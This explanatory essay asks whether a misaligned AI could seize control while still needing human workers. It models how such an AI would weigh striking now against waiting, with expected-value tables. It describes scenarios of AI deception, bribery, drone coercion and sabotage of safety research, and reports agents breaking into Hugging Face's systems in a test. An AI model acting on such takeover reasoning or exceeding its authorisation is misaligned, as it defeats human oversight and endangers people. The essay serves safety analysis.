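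Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in reply to Nate Soares in *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares had argued that an AI indifferent to people would kill them, both to use the resources they live on and to stop them from building a rival AI. Christiano answered that a powerful AI could spare humanity while giving up almost nothing, but that weak AI systems might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out those threats. Such threats are useful only if most people survive to comply.

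### Ruling people without replacing them

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on risks of human extinction, criticised RAND for concentrating on how hard it is to kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argued that people who seize power by force rarely kill all their subjects. They show their strength and leave enough opponents unable to resist. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction.

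One reader replied that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is a fair defence of RAND, but a study limited to extinction can't support the fifth step of the argument. RAND has treated loss of control as a separate problem. Another of its reports, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Such a failure could happen without anyone dying.

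An AI that ruled while it depended on people would need most of them only to keep doing their usual jobs. Someone who mines quartz may not know which company will use the chips made from it, and would probably keep turning up for work if an AI took over the decisions at the top. The same is true of most truck drivers and electricians. They would not have to support the AI, or even know about it, as long as somebody paid them on time.

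An AI that still needed people might be able to pay them. The Observatory suggests it could steal money and hire people to do whatever it needed, and it might also earn money by selling its work. Greenblatt would not call it a takeover if an AI gained power through payment or trade and largely kept its side of the deals. But individual deals could together produce an outcome most people didn't want. For example, ten million people might each accept a well-paid job from the AI without agreeing that it should run the country.

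Before any takeover, companies may set up the arrangements an AI would need to direct human workers. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it requires only better AI, not better robots. Many people would then do physical jobs under an AI's instructions as ordinary employees. Couriers and taxi drivers already take assignments from apps. A worker listening to instructions through an earpiece would have trouble telling whether the instructions still served the company's owners.

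Lee hopes that people would refuse to be ruled this way. He may be right, since people object to some kinds of control far more strongly than to others, and they may dislike an AI ruler more than an AI manager. But if he is also right that AI could run a society a decade or more before robots could replace its workers, we can infer little from his late date for self-sufficiency about when a takeover could happen.

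An AI clever enough to subjugate humanity would probably build robots, because they would be cheaper than looking after human workers, but building them would take time. Forethought points out that a company that trains a powerful AI can immediately run millions of copies of it, whereas someone who designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions. An AI could therefore become much better at strategy and persuasion while the world still had few robots.

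Cotra, too, thinks control could come before self-sufficiency. AI systems might get people to build what they still needed in secret, as the AI does in the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027. She therefore argues in Planned Obsolescence that people shouldn't wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting alignment and control measures in place.

### How much power workers would have

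The AI's dependence on people would also give them power over it. They could refuse to work, damage equipment or cut off the electricity. The harm to the AI would depend on how soon it ran short of something it needed. Chip engineers are harder to replace than grid operators, but a strike by them would take much longer to do damage. If every chip engineer stopped work and about a sixth of the AI's chips failed each year, nearly 70% would still be working two years later. If the local grid operators cut the power, the AI's data centres would be running on backup generators the same day.

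Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. People who knew that an AI had turned against them could switch off much of the hardware it ran on, but they would have to know which buildings to disconnect. If the AI was running in hundreds of them in many countries, switching off a few would only warn it. People would also need phones and computer networks to act together, and the AI might be watching or controlling those.

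People would depend on the AI as well. If AI systems organised a country's food deliveries, hospitals and payments, people who cut off all the AI systems would also hurt themselves, and they might run out of food before the AI ran out of chips. As in Cotra's farming example, each side could ruin the other, so being essential would no longer give humans a clear advantage.

The AI could hold out longer in one respect, because its files would survive a shutdown and it could run again if someone restored the power. But people would decide whether to restart it, and they could delete the files or switch on a safer system instead. An AI that expected people not to restart it would have a strong reason to avoid a stand-off.

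To prevent strikes and sabotage, a ruling AI would need a way to enforce its orders. Human police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or change sides, and governments have fallen when they did. Plots involving many people are also hard to keep secret, because anyone involved might talk. Copies of an AI might be able to keep a plot secret, but the AI would still need its human enforcers to see its orders as legitimate or be too frightened to refuse them.

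Machines might be able to enforce orders before they could do most physical work. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay about life after AGI, argues that people would be unable to organise resistance because AI could assign a tireless analyst to watch every person and drones could defeat rebels armed with rifles. The essay describes a world in which human workers no longer matter and a few humans still give the orders. But neither surveillance nor armed drones would require a robot economy. A drone can fight without the dexterity needed to repair a lithography machine, and manufacturers already make millions of drones a year, though mostly not for war.

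An AI might use armed drones to force people to work, which is probably the most serious weakness in the idea that workers could stop cooperating. But people would have to build, charge and repair the drones until other machines could do so, and the AI would have to keep those people loyal, or at least obedient, while they handled its weapons. Threats also work badly for skilled jobs, because a guard can see that a technician is at her bench but may not notice that she has left a bolt slightly loose. The AI might notice if it understood the work as well as she did, but not if it still depended on her tacit knowledge.

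An AI would therefore find it easiest to control people whose work it could check. As it learned more about each job, it would depend less on the worker's goodwill, even if it still needed their physical labor.

### Small groups that ruled large populations

The Existential Risk Observatory compares an AI takeover to the German conquest of the Netherlands in May 1940. The country of 9 million surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory calculates that Germany killed about 0.01% of the population to gain control. That leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting, but the figure is still below 0.05% with them included.

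Later in the occupation, Dutch workers tried to use their leverage. In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers went on strike at the request of the Dutch government in exile to hinder German troop movements. Germany brought in its own railwaymen to run military trains and temporarily stopped food shipments to the cities in the west. About 20,000 people died in the famine that followed, which also had other causes. The strike continued until the liberation in May 1945, but it took Allied armies to end the occupation.

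The Dutch case shows that an occupier can survive a strike if it has replacements and can make the strikers' families go hungry. Germany also had an army, and factories at home that Dutch workers couldn't stop. An AI without capable robots would have no replacements of its own. The Observatory's death rate indicates how few people a conqueror with Germany's advantages may have to kill, but it is little help in explaining how an AI would get them.

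British rule in India is a closer match because Britain relied heavily on the people it governed. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service ran a territory of nearly 300 million people with about a thousand senior officials, almost all British. Indians did most of the clerical work and policing, and made up about two-thirds of the army. Many of them needed the pay, some local rulers benefited from British rule, and opponents found it hard to unite. Britain also used violence against those who resisted.

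Indian leaders understood how much Britain relied on Indian help. From 1920 onwards, Gandhi urged Indians to withdraw that help by leaving government jobs, boycotting British goods and refusing to pay some taxes. In February 1946, a mutiny in the Royal Indian Navy spread to about 20,000 sailors. Britain left in August 1947. Historians disagree about how much the mutiny contributed to its departure, since the Second World War had also left Britain nearly bankrupt. Small groups can evidently rule for generations over people they depend on, but they can lose control quickly when soldiers and officials stop obeying.

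Unlike British officials in India, an AI could learn every local language, watch people far more closely and copy itself instead of waiting for recruits to arrive by ship. But it would also have more to lose. Britain could survive without India, and its officials could go home. An AI that lost control of the workers at its power stations could keep running only on other hardware it had already secured, which would need workers too.

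### When a few thousand people would be enough

An AI would need less control over humanity if it needed fewer people. Cotra told Lee that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would become very important in takeover scenarios. If the AI needed 50 million workers, it would have to get about one person in every 160 to cooperate, compared with about one in 800,000 if it needed 10,000.

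If the AI needed fewer people, buying their loyalty would also be cheaper. Paying 50 million people $1 million a year each would cost $50 trillion a year, a large share of what the world produces. Paying 10,000 people that much would cost $10 billion, which a large company could afford. The AI could probably also watch or threaten 10,000 people more easily than 50 million.

However, the 10,000 people would have to include those who knew how to do the remaining jobs, and they would have to be where the jobs were. If AI could direct unskilled workers through earpieces, skills would matter less, and it could send willing people wherever it needed them.

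Each worker the AI still needed would have more leverage. Ten thousand technicians might find it easier to organise a strike than 50 million miners, drivers and electricians in a hundred countries, and a handful of those technicians could stop a vital machine. Everyone else would have much less leverage, since the AI would lose nothing if they stopped working. Humanity's ability to resist would then depend on the loyalties of a very small and unrepresentative group.

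If Lee is right that even unreliable robots could replace the last thousand people, the stage when a few defectors would be enough might be short. An AI could still pass through that stage before anyone had worked out how many people it needed.

### Microscopic machines instead of robots

This assumes that an AI would replace people with familiar kinds of robots and factories. If the tiny, self-copying machines that Cotra mentioned to Lee could do the physical work, an AI might never need hundreds of millions of humanoids.

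Bacteria show that tiny things can copy themselves quickly from common materials. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines AI software eventually running inside similarly tiny machines, made from elements such as carbon and oxygen and able to replicate within hours. If such machines doubled every hour, one gram of them would become a million tonnes in 40 hours. Growth would slow well before then, as the machines ran out of food or overheated. But once a working design existed, making enough copies would probably not take years.

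The design would be the hard part. Chemists have doubted for decades that general-purpose machines could build things molecule by molecule. The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1996. In a 2003 exchange with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, he argued that a tiny robot arm could not control a chemical reaction by pushing atoms together. It would have to guide many neighbouring atoms at once, and there would be no room for enough "fingers" to hold them. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were trying to place.

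Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that living cells already assemble complicated molecules very precisely. Smalley answered that cells do this with enzymes working in water, which limits what they can make. No organism produces steel, copper wire or silicon crystals. Drexler thought mechanical systems could get around this limit, but nobody has since built the general-purpose assembler they were debating.

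A partly biological machine like the one Cotra describes would avoid some of Smalley's objections, because it could use the chemistry that cells already use. But that chemistry might not help with the AI's most pressing needs, since microbes can't string power lines or etch chips. To replace the production stack, the machines would have to build with metals and silicon or run the AI themselves. Brains show that living tissue can support intelligence without silicon, but moving an AI into such tissue would require another invention at least as difficult as the machines.

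Present-day biology is far from either. In 2010 Craig Venter's team synthesised a genome and got a bacterium to live on it, but they copied most of the genome from a natural one and put it into an existing cell. Engineers can also give microbes new abilities, such as making a drug. These achievements rely mostly on machinery that evolved over billions of years, whereas Cotra's route might require machinery that does things no cell has ever done.

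Cotra doesn't claim to know how the machines would work, but is unwilling to call this route very unlikely. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but he thinks it plausible that this would need a different technological approach that takes decades to develop.

Smalley's objections don't settle the question, because they apply to particular designs and an AI might find another one. But the AI would still have to run experiments, wait for cells to grow and correct its mistakes, because the behavior of molecules in water is difficult to calculate. The experiments might take only a few years if its predictions were very good, but much longer if they were only somewhat better than a human chemist's.

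Until the machines worked, the AI would still need people to run laboratories and keep the power on. The research might take only a few hundred people, who might not know what they were helping to make. If it succeeded, tens of millions of other workers could lose their leverage over the AI within months, without any unusual change in the number of humanoid robots or automated factories.

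## When a misaligned AI would have reason to act

An AI that could take control while it still needed people could instead wait until robots were able to run the economy. Human workers could then no longer stop it by cutting off its power or refusing to repair its hardware. But AI companies keep replacing their models, so an AI that waited might lose its chance.

### Carlsmith's five factors

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for taking over with its best plan that leaves people in charge. He assumes that the AI can make plans and stick to them, and that it cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Whether it tries then depends on five things:

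- its chance of success
- how much it would value the world it ended up controlling
- how much it would dislike what it had to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how bad failure would be
- how good its best alternative is

In a later essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to go on the run and live under another name, so the money is worth less to her than if she could stay home and spend it. She may also dislike stealing, fear the police and be quite happy with her job.

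The comparison can be written as a formula. Let *P* be the chance of success, *V* the value of success minus the unpleasantness of getting there, *F* the value of failure, and *N* the value of not trying. An attempt is worthwhile if

*P* × *V* + (1 − *P*) × *F* > *N*

For example, if *V* is 100, *F* is −50 and *N* is 40, the AI would leave people in charge unless *P* was above 60%.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting a takeover skip most of this, because they assume an AI so powerful that it could hardly fail. If failure is that unlikely, its consequences barely matter, and even a slight preference for controlling the world is enough to motivate an attempt. He recalls Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. Even a 1% risk that somebody would respond by shutting the AI down and destroying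 the paperclip would make the takeover look like a poor plan.

### How needing people changes the decision

An AI that depends on human workers is less likely to succeed in a takeover, because those workers could turn against it. Fighting could also destroy power stations and chip factories that the AI had no robots to rebuild, so it could fail to survive even if neither side won.

Dependence on humans also reduces what an AI would gain from a takeover. Carlsmith points out that someone might like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but see little point in conquering it with nuclear weapons and ruling the ruins. An AI with its own robots could repair a ruined world, but one without them would have to keep most of the economy working throughout the takeover.

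That rules out the most destructive methods and leaves mainly deception, bribery and threats. If there were many possible routes to power, an AI that disliked lying could probably find one that didn't require it. Carlsmith argues that its dislikes are more likely to stop it when there are only a few routes. Even fairly crude training against lying and hurting people might then help, whereas a much more powerful AI could find a way around it.

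The effect of a fully automated economy on the value of not attempting a takeover is less clear. While people supply electricity and chips, an AI can gain a lot by cooperating. One reader of Carlsmith's framework argued that it could sell its work and buy what it wanted, which would be safer than a war against humans and any other AIs that would lose if it won. Another reader expected misaligned AI to place almost no value on peaceful alternatives, because its goals would have so little in common with human ones. He thought it would choose plans that looked harmless but shifted power towards it.

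### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

The best reason for a misaligned AI to wait is that people are trying to build a robot workforce anyway. Companies want cheaper labour and governments want stronger armies, so the AI might only have to help them. Meanwhile it could earn their trust, and they might come to rely on its advice when making decisions. An AI with goals for the next million years would lose very little by waiting ten years.

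A misaligned AI that waited until AI could run an economy without humans might lose its chance to take over. A company might replace it with a newer model, retrain it until its goals changed, or discover what it was planning. A rival AI might expose it or take control first.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a fictional AI, CoCo-Q, that wants to seize power in March 2028 but knows it has no realistic chance. It mostly does what it is told, subtly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover. That December, its company deploys a more capable misaligned model, and AI eventually takes over. CoCo-Q had at most nine months before that deployment, too little time to wait for robots that could run an economy without humans.

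Replacement would matter less to an AI if its successor had the same goals. Redwood Research doubts that an early AI could count on this, because it would have to pass on its goals in secret, when the AI's own developers had worked openly and still failed to give it the goals they wanted. A successor with the same goals would also be no help to an AI that cared mainly about its own survival.

People might also have reason to act early. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard theory of war in which both sides usually do better by making a deal, because fighting destroys things they both want. Deals can still fail when power is shifting, because the side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep the same terms later. By the same reasoning, people who expected robots to end their leverage over an AI might shut it down while it still needed them. An AI that foresaw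 this would have a reason to strike first.

Goldstein's theory is about AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. It would matter less if people didn't notice they were losing leverage, which is quite possible during the ambiguous period Cotra expects.

### How long it would pay to wait

A made-up example shows how these reasons weigh against each other. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking over now and would have a 90% chance once it was self-sufficient. It values success equally in both cases. Each year it waits, it has a 20% chance of permanently losing the opportunity, which it considers exactly as bad as a failed attempt.

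If self-sufficiency is *T* years away, the AI's chance of still having the opportunity by then is 0.8 to the power *T*. Waiting and acting now are equally good when

0.9 × 0.8^*T* = 0.3

which gives a *T* of about 4.9 years. If robots will be ready in two years, waiting gives a 58% chance of success, nearly twice as good as acting now. If they are 20 years away, waiting gives only about 1%.

In this example, slow progress in robotics would remove the AI's reason to wait. If the AI really did have a 30% chance of success without robots, people should feel less safe on learning that robots were decades away.

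The result depends mostly on that condition. The table shows the longest worthwhile wait for other chances of early success and other levels of risk, with the later chance of success held at 90%.

| Chance of success now | 5% yearly risk of losing the opportunity | 10% yearly risk | 20% yearly risk | 50% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 years | 10 years | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 43 years | 21 years | 9.8 years | 3.2 years |
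| 1% | 88 years | 43 years | 20 years | 6.5 years |
| 0.1% | 133 years | 65 years | 30 years | 9.8 years |

If dependence on people made early success nearly impossible, waiting 20 years would improve the AI's chances instead of reducing them. With a 0.1% chance of success now and a 20% yearly risk, the wait would make success about ten times as likely. The disagreement about how much power human workers would have over an AI therefore matters as much here as any forecast about robots.

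Acting now with even a 0.1% chance of success would be better than waiting fifty years, Lee's median estimate, because the AI would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of still having the opportunity by then. But a 0.1% chance is still poor, and an AI with any reasonable alternative would do better never to try.

The example also treats being replaced as no better for the AI than failing, which may be too pessimistic. A retired AI might still get something it wanted, such as money spent on a cause it cared about. If being replaced were worth a fifth as much to the AI as taking over, it would do better to wait for up to 8.7 years, instead of 4.9, than to act early. If being replaced were worth 30% as much or more, acting early would never be better than waiting.

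This is part of the case for making deals with misaligned AI. Redwood Research suggests paying an AI, through a foundation that represents its interests, to reveal its misalignment and help make later models safe. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the hope that an AI that could attempt a takeover but was unsure of success might cooperate if given the option. But the AI would have to believe that people would keep their promise, and today it could not sue them if they didn't. Redwood Research expects deals to work best with AIs that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control, while more powerful ones might ignore the offer.

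An AI's chance of success would probably rise gradually instead of jumping from 30% to 90%. With a 20% yearly risk, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least a quarter, such as from 30% to 37.5%. An AI that was quickly gaining trust might wait a few years, then act when it began gaining trust more slowly, while a robot economy was still far away.

The yearly risk could also change. If people became more suspicious as self-sufficiency approached, it might be 20% for two years and 50% for the next two. The AI would then have a 14% chance of success if it waited all four years, compared with 37% if the yearly risk stayed at 20%, and acting now would be the better choice.

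Saklakov (2026) reaches a simpler result in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, which is that an AI should take over immediately or never. In his model, the AI earns a fixed reward at each step until humans shut it down. If there is a 1% chance of shutdown at each step and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the one before, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward. Taking over is worth 99 steps minus whatever the AI loses by doing it, so the AI takes over if that loss is below about 49 steps.

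Waiting never helps the AI in this model, because takeover always succeeds and the odds can't improve. Saklakov also assumes that the rewards continue forever after a takeover, which an AI that still needed people to run its power stations couldn't rely on. His result fits much better for an AI that is already self-sufficient and certain to win than for one facing the choice in the example.

### The order of events in AI 2027

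An AI has options between an open attack and doing nothing. In the "race" ending of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American company keeps developing its AI as fast as it can to stay ahead of China. The AI gains control gradually and turns violent only after it has stopped needing people.

By December 2027, the company's AI, Agent-5, is a trusted adviser to senior US officials. It could plausibly launch a coup, but people could still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and far more physical power. Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. It would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years later, while a failed coup might stop it permanently. It therefore trades favours and slants its advice, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

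In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and directs human workers through phones and augmented reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor that serves them both, and people realise they are obsolete. The successor waits until mid-2030, when humans are getting in the way of its expanding industry, then kills almost everyone.

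Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In their story, people lose control about two and a half years before the killing, and they spend much of that time building the robots that will replace them. With the odds from the made-up example, an AI would do better to wait that long even if it had a 35% risk each year of losing the opportunity. If building the robots took 20 years, waiting would be better only if the risk stayed below about 5% a year.

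The scenario's other ending shows what that risk could look like. In a video retelling by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Agent-4 plans to pass its own goals on to its successor, Agent-5, and researchers find evidence of this. A committee then has to decide whether to slow down. In the second ending, it votes 6–4 to do so, researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts the AI down. Agent-4 had been patient in both endings but wins only in the first.

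### Whether AI 2027's robots could arrive that fast

In AI 2027, industry grows much faster than it ever has. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this growth to the conversion of factories during the Second World War, but assume that a million superintelligent AIs could manage the process about five times faster.

If humanoid robot output were 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière imagine, it would have to grow 60-fold to reach a million a month within a year. That would mean doubling about every two months, far faster than in any of their wartime cases. Better management by AI might help, but nobody has shown that it could speed up production that much.

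In the scenario, once the zones are running, their economy doubles in about a year without outside help, and faster while it can trade with the human economy. A year is close to Binder's estimate, although the scenario's reasoning is rougher. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. But the plant doesn't build more car factories, and the comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks and parts suppliers it relies on. Binder's calculation includes those industries, but in it the first doubling of today's economy takes four to five years.

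Some of the later growth seems too fast for the scenario's own figures. At one doubling a year, the robot economy would be little more than twice as large in early 2030 as at the end of 2028. But by early 2030 it has filled all the special zones and large parts of the ocean, which would take many more doublings, so growth must have sped up enormously. Kokotajlo and colleagues think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or less, but they call all of this hard to predict.

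Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their views of the scenario's first half more than once. In November 2025, they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median had been somewhat later. Their forecasts then moved later, and then earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed things down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

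The change followed a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if that is right, AI is speeding up its own development about five months earlier than in the scenario.

Others have also revised their forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks it is possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control in 2027, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below half.

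These revisions concern AI research, and progress in robotics has not sped up to match. If AI became able to take control in 2027 and self-sufficient in 2036, Cotra's date, it would face a nine-year wait instead of the scenario's two and a half. With the made-up odds, waiting would then give it a 12% chance of success, compared with 30% if it acted at once. Faster progress in software could therefore make AI 2027's strategy of waiting less attractive, unless the AI could build influence early and keep the risk of discovery very low.

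### AI that doesn't plan that far ahead

An AI would wait for robots only if it cared about what happened years later. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into other computers might help in principle, but it wouldn't have time to use them. It would also have no reason to spend five years preparing a takeover.

Developers may not be able to tell how far ahead an AI's goals extend. According to *Scheming AIs*, training doesn't directly reward a model for caring about anything beyond a limited period, and it penalises a model that gives up reward now for something later. But a model that learned to collect gold coins might want them for ever, because during training that goal could produce the same behaviour as wanting them only until the end of the game. It might also measure time in steps or words instead of days, which makes it harder to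 predict how it would treat a plan lasting several years.

AI systems have already taken serious unauthorised actions without any apparent long-term plan. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would be scored.

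The attack was not a takeover attempt, and the agents could not have survived without people. An AI waiting for a robot workforce would have avoided an attack so likely to draw attention. The agents' behaviour is a reason to doubt that AI systems will hold back from dangerous actions just because doing so would serve them better in the long run.
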